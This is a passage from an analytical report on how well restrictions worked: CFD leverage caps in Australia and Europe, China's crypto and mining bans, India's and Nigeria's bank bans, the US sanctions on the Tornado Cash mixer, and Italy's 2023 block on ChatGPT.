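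The two groups together lost about A$201 million per quarter in 2023–24, after subtracting the winners' profits. That is well below the A$371 million that retail clients alone lost in the year before the order, but above the average of A$165 million for the last two quarters of that year. Some wholesale clients are experienced traders who would have taken these risks under any rules. We can't tell how much harm moved with the people who switched without knowing how much they had lost as retail clients.

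Six of ten sellers that ASIC surveyed transferred about 50,000 foreign retail clients to offshore affiliates, mostly in places without similar limits, between the end of February and the end of April 2021. Many foreign clients had come to Australian sellers only after Europe introduced its caps, so some had probably avoided two sets of rules. The Australian figures do not include the transferred clients' later losses.

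Australians were less likely to leave. The number of active Australian retail accounts was about 5% higher under the order than in the year before. In an industry survey that ASIC quotes, 10% of investors said they had moved to offshore platforms because of the order, while one seller estimated that a third of Australian traders did at least some of their trading offshore.

European sellers used the same two methods. LeapRate's *ESMA warns providers selling CFDs to retail clients* describes how some advertised professional status or offered rewards for obtaining it, and some encouraged clients to move their accounts to affiliates outside the EU. ESMA replied that clients had to meet the legal tests for professional status, and that unauthorised foreign firms could serve EU residents only if the client approached them first. Its order also banned knowingly helping a seller get around the limits.

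ASIC later responded more forcefully. Between October 2024 and December 2025 it reviewed 52 sellers and got some of them to block Australians from the websites of their offshore affiliates. It then began a separate review of how sellers classify wholesale clients.

ASIC also found that more than half the sector had breached the order itself. These sellers gave "margin discounts" to clients who held opposing bets on the same asset, which let the clients take larger positions than the caps allowed. Evasion had therefore been common among licensed firms for some time, although ASIC got 28 of them to refund clients more than A$36 million.

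### Britain's ban on crypto derivatives

Britain went further than the 2:1 cap on cryptocurrency CFDs and banned their sale to retail clients. The FCA's ban took effect in January 2021 and also covered other derivatives and exchange-traded notes based on cryptocurrencies. An exchange-traded note is a debt security that follows the price of an asset and trades on an exchange. In October 2025 the FCA let retail clients buy the notes again if they were listed on a recognised British exchange, but it kept the ban on derivatives.

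The distinction is reasonable, because a client who pays for a note in full can lose the whole amount but is not betting with 30 or 500 times the deposit. The ban also left people free to buy cryptocurrency directly instead of through a CFD, which still exposed them to large price swings but without the leverage. In the bookkeeping formula, d may have been high, but r was probably lower than for a client who bought the same CFD from an offshore seller.

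### Is this the clearest case of reduced harm?

Of the financial cases, the Australian CFD order has the best evidence that a restriction reduced the harm it targeted. The short-selling bans did not clearly make banks safer, and the study of the market access rule measured trading costs rather than accidents. The Australian order targeted clients' losses, which sellers recorded and which fell sharply when the order began. This is evidence of a large fall in losses among the retail clients the order covered, but not of a 91% fall in the harm from CFDs as a whole.

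Licensing made much of this possible. ASIC could demand figures from every licensed seller, compare them and obtain refunds, none of which it could do with an unlicensed website abroad. The regulators also capped leverage instead of banning CFDs, which helped because most clients could keep trading in a less dangerous form and had less reason to look for another seller. Of the 32 investors who wrote to ASIC, 20 said the order had not changed their trading.

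Regulators also had to justify the measures with evidence, because the test was published and the measures had an expiry date. A longer term let them collect more of that evidence. ASIC's order initially ran until May 2022, which gave ASIC time to collect two full quarters of results before deciding whether to extend it, whereas ESMA's first review relied on a single month.

ASIC's order now expires on 23 May 2027, and Chmiel (2026) reported in *ASIC Sets Q4 Consultation on CFD Leverage Rules Ahead of 2027 Expiry* that the regulator would consult on extending it again. As part of that consultation, ASIC could compare how much clients who switched to wholesale status lost before the order with how much they lose now. If they lose at least as much now, tightening the test for wholesale status could do more good than lowering the leverage caps again.

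## National bans on cryptocurrency trading and mining

Britain's ban on crypto derivatives left people free to buy the currencies themselves. China tried to stop people from buying the currencies as well. India and Nigeria left cryptocurrency legal but forbade banks to serve the companies that trade it.

Most people buy cryptocurrency through an exchange, a company that matches buyers with sellers and usually holds their money and coins. In peer-to-peer trading, the buyer pays the seller directly, often by bank transfer, and a website may hold the coins until the money arrives. Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns new bitcoins. A government can cut off the bank accounts that exchanges need and the large amounts of electricity that big mines use, but two people trading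 by phone are much harder to find.

### China closes its exchanges, 2017

On 4 September 2017 China banned initial coin offerings, in which new businesses raise money by selling digital tokens to the public. It also began shutting down domestic cryptocurrency exchanges that month. Fulco, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, credited the crackdown with cutting China's share of world trading from 90% to 1%.

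Most of that fall came early in 2017, months before the ban, when the big Chinese exchanges started charging trading fees. According to *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025), the share of bitcoin trading in Chinese currency dropped from about 90% to less than 10% within a few days. Much of the lost volume was probably fake. Before the fees, anyone could inflate an exchange's volume for free, and *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (2018) reports that exchanges had overstated it by up to 40 times. If the true volume was one-fortieth of the reported figure, and exchanges elsewhere reported accurately, China's real share before the fees was about 18%.

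Some of the real trading moved elsewhere. After China's restrictions, bitcoin trading rose by more than 25% in Korean won and by 20% in Japanese yen, according to *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022). Huobi and OKCoin, two of the largest Chinese exchanges, expanded abroad, and traders in China switched to peer-to-peer sites. They also bought Tether, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one US dollar, through brokers or foreign bank accounts, according to the World Economic Forum (2022).

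Zhang and Gregoriou (2020), in *The price and liquidity impact of China forbidding initial coin offerings*, found that China's ban on these offerings temporarily reduced returns and liquidity for the 100 largest cryptocurrencies.

China's ban, announced in the same month as South Korea's, also affected coin offerings in countries that had not banned them. *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, tracks offerings in up to 108 countries from 2015 to 2019. At first, entrepreneurs elsewhere rushed to launch offerings, probably because they feared their own governments would be next. Most of the extra offerings had poor ratings, and investors did not invest more overall. In the longer term the number of offerings fell, especially poorly rated ones, so the average rating rose.

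Bellavitis and colleagues conclude that the bans eventually improved the market. The evidence that the bans caused the early rush is convincing, because the rush is hard to explain without them. The evidence that they caused the later improvement is less convincing, because cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018 and would have driven away weak projects anyway. The bans could also have changed expectations in all countries at once, which leaves no clearly unaffected country for comparison.

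### The mining ban of 2021

China tolerated mining longer than trading. In early 2018 the central bank told local regulators to stop giving miners preferential treatment and, soon afterwards, to scale mining down, according to *The Looming Threat of China* (2018). The government announced a full crackdown in May 2021, and miners across the country switched off their machines in June.

The usual measure of mining is hashrate, the number of guesses at the puzzle that computers make each second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, estimates how much of the world's hashrate each country has. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, gives its figures up to the ban, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) continues them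 to January 2022. The last row of this table comes from Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, which uses a different method:

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| *Mining ban* | | | |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | about 1.6% |

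China's share was already falling by about 1.5 percentage points a month before the ban. At that pace it would have reached about 32% in January 2022 even without the ban, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the ban's effect.

Chinese mining did collapse in the summer of 2021, though. Anyone can estimate the whole network's hashrate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, without knowing where the miners are. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) uses the fall in that total to estimate that the ban hit 51% of Bitcoin mining. This is close to the 44% that Cambridge's revised data place in China in April, so most Chinese mining must have stopped.

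The world's hashrate fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June and was back to 194 EH/s by 21 December, almost its level before the ban. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that a recovery is likely because Bitcoin pays out roughly the same number of coins each day, however many computers compete for them. Suppose 100 identical machines share $100 a day, and a ban switches off 50. The other 50 now earn $2 each instead of $1, so people abroad can profit by buying the idle machines and plugging them in, until earnings fall back to about $1 each. In the long run, a ban in one country reduces world mining only if it lowers the price of bitcoin or if miners run out of places with cheap power.

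Trucks carried many of the Chinese machines into Kazakhstan. The head of sales at a large mining company there said that calls surged after the Chinese announcement, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). Kazakhstan's power grid suffered repeated outages later that year, and its government raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones.

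### How researchers locate miners

Miners usually join a pool, which combines their computing power (hashrate) and shares the rewards. A pool can see the internet address of each miner who connects to it. The Cambridge centre asks several pools to add up their miners' hashrate by country, then assumes that the rest of the world's hashrate is distributed the same way. Its sample has covered between 32% and 38% of world hashrate, mostly from pools once headquartered in China.

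A miner can appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy service. The centre's figures put 3.1% of world mining in Germany and 2.0% in Ireland, although it knows of no significant mining in either. Miners normally have a reason not to do this, because a longer connection delays their answers and can make them lose rewards. A ban gives them a much stronger reason to hide their location, so the location data become least reliable when researchers want to measure the ban's effect.

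China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3% in September, or 30 EH/s. The centre thinks it unlikely that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It suggests that many had kept mining in secret behind foreign IP addresses, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

The centre's totals support this explanation. Between August and September, world hashrate rose by only about 16 EH/s, while China's recorded hashrate rose by 30 EH/s. Recorded hashrate outside China must have fallen by about 14 EH/s, even though miners abroad were installing new machines. The simplest explanation is that at least 14 EH/s was already in China in August but was recorded elsewhere. If so, China's true share in August was at least 12%, and the zero in the table makes the ban look more complete than it was.

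### Results in China and worldwide

Covert mining has survived in China for five years. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that industry sources repeatedly named the western region of Xinjiang as the main location. According to Philpot, China had about 115 EH/s of hashrate in June 2026, down 8% in a year as the authorities pursued miners in Xinjiang. American hashrate rose by 7% over the same period, which suggests that enforcement caused at least part of the Chinese decline.

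China now has more hashrate than the roughly 85 to 90 EH/s it had before the ban. But newer machines make many more guesses per unit of electricity, so covert mining may use less power than legal mining did. If China still had 44% of the world's mining, it would have more than 400 EH/s. The ban probably keeps a large amount of mining out of China, but we can't say how much because China's share was falling anyway.

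The ban did not reduce mining worldwide for long. The network's hashrate was about 940 EH/s in June 2026, nearly five times its level before the ban. It has fallen recently, mainly because low bitcoin prices have made older machines unprofitable.

The ban may even have increased carbon emissions. Chinese miners used to move their machines to Sichuan each rainy season for its cheap hydropower. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during the season, while the share in Xinjiang, which relied mainly on coal, fell from 55% to 10%. The 2021 ban ended this migration. Cambridge Judge Business School cites a study by de Vries and colleagues suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. If so, r in the bookkeeping formula would be above 1 for carbon. For electricity demand in China, r would be close to zero, because machines that moved abroad no longer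 use Chinese power.

### China's ban on all crypto transactions

On 24 September 2021, China's central bank and nine other agencies declared all crypto-related services illegal, including those that exchange ordinary money for cryptocurrency. By then, Chinese traders could buy cryptocurrency with yuan only from individual dealers on the peer-to-peer markets of exchanges such as Huobi and Binance.

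The price of Tether on these markets is a quick measure of the shock. One Tether should cost as much yuan as one US dollar, but it becomes cheaper if many people in China want to sell and few dare to buy. A day after the announcement, Tether cost 4.3% less than a dollar, according to The Block's *USDT sell-off against yuan intensifies on crypto OTCs after China's crackdown* (2021). Blockworks' *Many Exchanges in China Continue to Operate OTC Desks Despite ‘Ban’* reported that by 28 September the discount had shrunk to about 1% and the dealers were still trading.

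The quick recovery shows that traders soon stopped expecting the authorities to close these markets. The price can recover if buyers and sellers leave in equal numbers, so it doesn't show how many customers left. But trading clearly continued, since Chinese investors made an estimated $1.15 billion from cryptocurrency in 2023, the fourth-highest total of any country, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Continued Outsized Role in the Cryptocurrency Industry*.

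### India and the missing evidence of harm

On 6 April 2018, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), ordered the banks and other firms it regulates not to serve anyone dealing in virtual currencies. The order took effect immediately, but firms had three months to drop existing customers. It left cryptocurrency legal, but Dewan and Naik (2020), in *Let's Trade Crypto*, describe it as effectively a ban on trading.

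Some Indian exchanges responded by becoming peer-to-peer marketplaces, holding the coins while the buyer paid the seller's bank account directly. Banks still carried the payments but could no longer recognise them by the exchange's name. Some banks went further than the order required. In May 2018, one exchange company asked to close its account and withdraw about 120 million rupees. Its bank did not release the money, although the RBI said it had never ordered a freeze.

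An industry association and several exchanges challenged the order, and the Supreme Court struck it down on 4 March 2020 in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v Reserve Bank of India* (Ramasubramanian, 2020). The court accepted that the RBI had wide powers and could act before any harm occurred. But it also applied a test of proportionality. In the version that the judgment quotes from British and Canadian cases, a court asks four questions:

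- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
- Does the measure serve that aim?
- Would a less intrusive measure have worked?
- Do the benefits outweigh the damage to the people affected?

The RBI had not considered milder measures before issuing the order. In September 2019, after the court told it to respond to the exchanges, it rejected their proposed safeguards one by one. For example, it argued that requiring exchanges to hold more capital would not make transactions easier to trace. The court chose not to examine these answers closely, so its ruling did not depend on whether a milder measure would have worked.

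The lack of evidence mattered more. Ramasubramanian, who wrote the judgment, said the RBI had to show "at least some semblance of any damage suffered by its regulated entities". In five years or more, the RBI had not found that exchanges had harmed any bank. Its order had nonetheless crippled the exchanges by cutting them off from banking, while the RBI insisted that virtual currencies were not banned. The government had not settled on a policy either. One of its committees first proposed letting people trade on recognised exchanges, and within a year recommended a total ban instead.

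The RBI had pointed to other serious harms, though none was damage to a bank. It said that 5 million Indians were trading 1 billion rupees a day despite its warnings, that one fraud had taken 20 billion rupees, and that criminals and terrorists could use cryptocurrency to move money. The committee had also warned that a ban might make illegal activity harder for the police and regulators to track.

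Exchanges had used Indian banks for years before the order, so the RBI could have counted the frauds and suspicious payments that passed through their accounts and compared them with those of other businesses of similar size. A high rate would have been evidence of risk even if no bank had yet lost money. This weakens the objection that the ruling is unfair to regulators because a successful precaution prevents the damage that would justify it. The objection is a good one when a regulator acts against something new, which has no such record to check.

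The court struck down the order after it had been in force for almost 23 months. From 2022, India taxed gains on cryptocurrency at 30%, and it also introduced a 1% withholding tax on most sales.

### Nigeria's bank ban

The Central Bank of Nigeria issued a similar order on 5 February 2021, telling banks to close the accounts of crypto exchanges and people who traded cryptocurrency. Users and exchanges turned to peer-to-peer trading and vouchers, according to the law firm AELEX. A customer buys a voucher code from a seller and redeems it on the exchange, so the exchange doesn't need its own bank account.

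It is hard to say how much of this growth the ban caused, because the naira was also losing value, which gave Nigerians a reason to buy Tether or bitcoin regardless of the banking rules. Researchers could compare peer-to-peer trading in Nigeria with trading in other African countries that had weak currencies but no bank ban. If the ban mainly displaced trading, Nigeria's peer-to-peer volume should have jumped in February 2021 by about as much as trading on ordinary exchanges fell.

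Nigeria's laws soon conflicted with the ban. A May 2022 law against money laundering classed crypto companies as financial institutions and required them to check their customers and report suspicious transactions, as Templars' *Navigating the Regulatory Headwinds for Crypto Exchanges in Nigeria* (2024) explains. For the next 19 months, the state expected these companies to help detect crime while denying them access to banks. Peer-to-peer sellers who dealt privately did no such checks, so this substitute for the exchanges may have enabled more money laundering than the exchanges did.

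Nigeria's central bank lifted the ban on 22 December 2023, after almost three years, and published rules for crypto companies' bank accounts. In *Key Milestones*, it explains that regulation had become necessary because virtual assets were now influential enough to affect monetary stability. Banks still could not trade cryptocurrency for themselves. The Investments and Securities Act of 2025 then put exchanges, which Nigeria had told banks to drop four years earlier, under the country's securities regulator.

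## Sanctions on Tornado Cash, software without an operator

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose currency is ether. No company runs it, so there was no operator to cut off from its banks, as Nigeria's central bank could do with crypto exchanges. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, even its developers could not switch it off.

### How the mixer works

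Anyone can look up every payment on Ethereum. The records show addresses rather than names, but anyone who learns that an address is yours can see its balance and every payment you have made from it. A mixer hides the link between the addresses that send and receive money.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how Tornado Cash works. Users deposit a fixed sum, such as 1 or 100 ether, into a pool with other people's deposits of the same size. Each user's computer generates a secret and attaches a code derived from it to the deposit. To withdraw, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. The program then sends the money to a new address. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, an onlooker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing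 who made a given withdrawal.

A new address has no ether to pay the network's transaction fee, and sending it some from an old address would link the two. Users can therefore ask a "relayer" to submit the withdrawal and pay the fee in return for a small share of the money.

The pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. The developers could update them at first, but gave up that power in 2020 in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, according to Judge Don Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). At least 20 contracts became permanently unchangeable, so nobody can delete them or block anyone from using them. The developers could still change some optional parts, such as the register of relayers.

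### What the sanctions could reach

The sanctions took effect on 8 August 2022. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) said people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, listed the website and 37 smart contracts, which barred Americans from dealing with them. There was no sign that traders anticipated the sanctions. TORN, a token that lets its holders vote on the project's optional features, reached a local peak the day before the announcement and then lost about 60% of its value in a few days.

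OFAC could not stop the contracts, but it could frighten the businesses that people used to reach them:

| Service | What it could block | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The easiest way to deposit and withdraw | It went offline, but users could still send commands straight to the contracts |
| Code hosting | The main public copy of the source code | GitHub removed the code and later restored it |
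| Stablecoin issuers | Their own dollar-linked coins, but not ether | Circle froze its coins at the listed addresses |
| Exchanges | Swapping mixed ether for ordinary money | Some blocked transfers involving Tornado Cash |
| Wallets and connection providers | Commands sent through their software | Major wallets blocked the mixer's website or showed warnings, and some connection providers refused its transactions |
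| Mining pools and block builders | Transactions in the blocks they assembled | Some refused them and others carried on |

The order also affected people who had done nothing. Anyone can send ether to an address without its owner's consent, so a stranger could put an American in technical breach by sending them a few dollars from the mixer, as Fortune (2022) reported. OFAC later offered licences to users who wanted to withdraw their money from the pools, and made clear that people could still work with the source code.

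### The fall in use

The most detailed study of the sanctions, *Regulating Decentralized Systems* from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), covers all deposits and withdrawals in the active ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of about 72%. The number of new addresses making deposits fell by about 76%, from about 297 a week to 70.

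Other estimates of the fall range from 68% to 97%. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that inflows fell 68% in the first 30 days (Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*), while *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) found that daily transactions fell 97%. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Cristodaro and colleagues report a fall of more than 90% within a month, from an earlier average on Ethereum of more than 3,800 deposits a week. But they count only 201,751 deposits in the ether pools up to June 2025. Even if all of these came before the sanctions, the average would have been below 1,500 a week, so the 3,800 figure must describe an unusually busy period.

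None of these studies has a good comparison group. Brownworth and colleagues call one of their tests a difference-in-differences, but it compares pools of different sizes, all of which OFAC had sanctioned. Use of mixers had already peaked in April 2022, and Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, within days of the sanctions. Because the abrupt fall came in the week of 8 August, the sanctions very likely caused most of the decline, but we can't separate their effect from that of the arrest.

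### Money returned to the pools

A mixer's protection depends on how many deposits it holds, since each one is a possible source for the next withdrawal. Many users withdrew in August 2022, but Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools gradually refilled. By the end of 2023, the smaller pools held at least as much as before the sanctions. The 100-ether pool, which holds most of the money, recovered less fully.

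The recovery is probably real, although Cristodaro and colleagues report that the ether pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and were still shrinking in 2025. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits for each pool in their own table leaves a total of about 148,000 ether in June 2025, roughly twice what a loss of two-thirds would have left. Wu and Bear also found that deposits exceeded withdrawals after the sanctions.

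Although the money in the pools recovered, the pools in 2023 probably gave users less privacy than their balances suggest, because far fewer new depositors were joining each week. If one person makes 50 deposits, the pool gains 50 deposits, but an investigator has only one more suspect.

### Which intermediaries complied

An Ethereum transaction takes effect only when it enters a block, a batch of entries in the blockchain. Miners assembled these blocks until September 2022. After the sanctions, at least one mining pool, Ethermine, stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022).

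Ethereum then replaced mining with a system in which the network picks a "proposer" at random to add each block. Most proposers buy a ready-made block from a specialist "builder". They see who built the block and how much they will be paid for using it, but not the transactions inside.

Brownworth and colleagues followed 12 large builders that made about 79% of all blocks. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose from September 2022, so the builders as a group were not excluding them. On 17 August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions, and within weeks several large builders stopped including these transactions. Before the ruling, these builders may have doubted that the sanctions were lawful or applied to them.

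After the ruling, one company, Titan Builder, carried nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the 12 builders still handled. Brownworth and colleagues see this as a sign that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile. A refusal by Titan would have mattered, but users hardly noticed the earlier refusals by other builders. Titan built 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks, and a new block appears about every 12 seconds, so a user whom every other builder refused would have waited about two minutes on average.

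Proposers changed even less. The two largest, which together proposed 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, while some smaller ones never accepted any. The smaller proposers showed that refusing was practical, because a proposer can avoid builders known to include the mixer's transactions. Money does not explain why the others kept accepting these blocks, since they paid proposers lower fees. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the motive was philosophical. Some proposers may instead have thought that accepting the blocks was legal, which may have been true for those outside the United States.

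### Who left, criminals or lawful users?

How much the fall in use reduced harm depends on whose use fell. TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* compared February to July 2022 with the same months of 2023. Total deposits fell from over $2.8 billion to $425 million, or about 85%, while deposits the firm could identify as illicit fell by about 77%. Lawful deposits therefore fell by a larger percentage than illicit ones. TRM says the illicit share of deposits nearly doubled, but its two percentages imply that it rose by only about half.

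For a rough estimate in dollars, suppose that 30% of the money was illicit before the sanctions. This matches a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate, cited by Wu and Bear, that about 70% of the volume was non-illicit. Illicit deposits would then have fallen from $840 million to about $193 million in six months, and lawful deposits from almost $2 billion to about $232 million, a drop of 88%.

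The St. Louis estimate is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's $7 billion. If all $7 billion was laundered and made up 30% of deposits, total deposits would have reached about $23 billion by August 2022. But three years of deposits at the early 2022 rate would have come to less than $17 billion, so the Treasury's figure probably includes a lot of lawful money.

Wu and Bear found that the share of depositors who had received their ether from a centralised exchange, which normally checks its customers' identities, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. The remaining users also tended to deposit within a day of creating a new wallet, as someone in a hurry to hide stolen money might. But exchanges were now blocking transfers to the mixer, so lawful customers who still wanted privacy had a reason to move their ether through another wallet first. Some exchange customers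 may therefore have kept using the mixer without being counted as exchange customers.

Thieves kept using Tornado Cash. Wu and Bear cite a 2025 study, *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions*, which found that attackers used it in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents up to the middle of that year. North Korean hackers, however, largely moved to Bitcoin mixers such as Sinbad, according to TRM Labs. The American authorities then sanctioned or seized several of those mixers, and by 2025 the most skilled launderers were using decentralised exchanges and "bridges", which move money from one blockchain to another.

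Nobody has measured how much harder laundering became, so r in the bookkeeping formula is unknown. If illicit use of Tornado Cash fell by 77% and all of the lost use moved elsewhere, e is 0.23 and d is 0.77. Laundering would then not have fallen if the substitutes served criminals just as well (r = 1), and would have fallen by about 15% if they worked only 80% as well (r = 0.8). The early move to Sinbad may have helped the authorities more than this calculation suggests, because Sinbad had an operator, with servers that police could seize.

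The loss to lawful users is easier to see. One of the people who sued the Treasury had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, and another had started using it after someone linked his crypto activity to his home address. Average daily transactions across all of Ethereum's privacy services fell by 48%, so many people probably gave up on privacy instead of switching to another service.

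Those who did switch mostly chose Railgun, whose share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network grew from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. Since May 2023, Railgun has checked deposits against lists of addresses linked to hacks, scams and sanctions. A thief can pass this check by depositing before anyone has noticed the theft. A newer service, Privacy Pools, checks at withdrawal, which gives investigators more time.

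### The courts and the developers

Six users sued the Treasury in September 2022. They lost in the Texas court, but a federal appeals court ruled for them on 26 November 2024. The law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning a thing includes the power to keep others from using it. Nobody has that power over the unchangeable smart contracts, so they are not property that the law allows the president to block.

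The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He also noted that the sanctions did not prevent the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. But the ruling covered only the unchangeable contracts and left open whether Tornado Cash as an organisation could be a lawful target. Willett suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law.

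The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, after more than two and a half years. It cited the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, according to the law firm Steptoe. Cristodaro and colleagues found no revival in use over the next three months. People may still have feared legal trouble, because the government was still prosecuting one of the developers, Roman Storm.

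Prosecutors charged Storm in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, break sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge but could not agree on money laundering. In February 2026 Wu and Bear still described the legal position as incomplete. Another founder, Roman Semenov, had been under personal sanctions since 2023, and OFAC (2025) kept one individual's property blocked when it delisted the mixer. Prosecuting developers may discourage people from writing new mixers, but it has no effect on contracts that already run without their developers.

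### Control through surrounding services

A government that can't recall or disable copies of a program can still act against the services that make it easy to use. This worked well at first against Tornado Cash because most users had relied on a website, an ordinary wallet and an exchange. People who could manage without these services kept using it, and by 1 October 2022, less than two months after the sanctions, 487 addresses had deposited another $62.6 million.

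The pressure weakened as other services accepted traffic that established block builders refused. Titan built its first block in February 2023, six months after the sanctions, and was soon carrying most of this traffic. Tornado Cash's source code was public, so anyone could also launch a copy under another name. The same problem would arise with an open-weight AI model, which people could move from one hosting company to another or run on their own machines.

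Services differ in how easily users can replace them. Blocking a transaction at the builder stage requires nearly every builder to refuse, because a single willing builder can add it to a block. Exchanges are a better place to apply pressure, because a thief who wants ordinary money has to find a buyer with a bank account, and there are few large buyers. Investigators could test this by tracing the proceeds of known thefts from before and after August 2022 and measuring how much reached an exchange, how long it took and how much the exchange froze. If thieves cashed out as much as before, and as quickly, the sanctions mainly reduced lawful users' privacy.

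## National blocks on chatbots, from Italy in 2023 onwards

Unlike Tornado Cash, a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers has an operator, who can block a country by refusing connections from its internet addresses. OpenAI blocked Italy this way on 31 March 2023, four months after releasing ChatGPT, and restored access on 28 April. Governments have since acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

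### The Italian order

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI found a fault that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against the company. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), no press report had warned of the order, so few people can have changed their behaviour in advance.

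The Garante said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, recounts the last two complaints.

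Formally, the order restricted OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. The company had 20 days to tell the Garante what other steps it had taken, and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

The block prevented some of these harms better than others. It kept most Italian children off ChatGPT and stopped most Italians from entering new personal information. But OpenAI had already trained the model on Italians' data, and a user in France could still ask about someone in Milan and get a false answer. In the bookkeeping formula, coverage was high for children's use and low for false statements. The block was more useful as pressure on OpenAI to change the product.

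### Nine conditions for the return

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and the two sides talked by video on 5 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, which this table groups by concern. The Garante would suspend its order only after OpenAI met the conditions due by 30 April.

| Concern | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
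| People did not know how OpenAI used their data | Publish an explanation and show it to Italian users before they signed up | 30 April |
| | Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |
| Legal basis for training on users' data | Stop relying on its contract with users, and rely on their consent or its own "legitimate interest" | 30 April |
| People could not refuse | Offer online tools for objecting to the use of their data | 30 April |
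| False statements about people | Let people request a correction, or deletion if a correction was technically impossible | 30 April |
| Children | Ask users their age and turn away minors | 30 April |
| | Submit a plan for stronger age checks, to start by 30 September | 31 May |

ChatGPT returned two days before the main deadline. OpenAI had also extended some of the new information to people outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), so pressure from one country changed the service in others.

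These restart conditions were good in that OpenAI knew exactly what to do and the Garante could check whether it had done it. But a company could meet them without reducing the harm much. The first age check relied on whatever age the user typed in. The correction tool helped only people who had discovered a false statement about themselves, and the order did not require OpenAI to retrain its model.

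The studies of the block measured what users lost, but not whether fewer children used ChatGPT afterwards or whether ChatGPT made fewer false statements. OpenAI could have supplied some of this evidence by counting how many users the age check turned away and how many of them returned minutes later and entered an earlier date of birth.

In *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, Gualdi and Cordella call the ban flawed because the authorities did not account for how generative AI differs from other technologies. This is a fair criticism of blocking users as a remedy for data already in a model. It applies less to the April conditions, which allowed for the possibility that OpenAI could not correct what its model had learned.

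The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had broken data protection law (PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). The emergency order had changed the product within a month, but three years of ordinary enforcement produced no lasting fine and no ruling on whether the Garante's complaints were correct.

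### What happened to programmers' work

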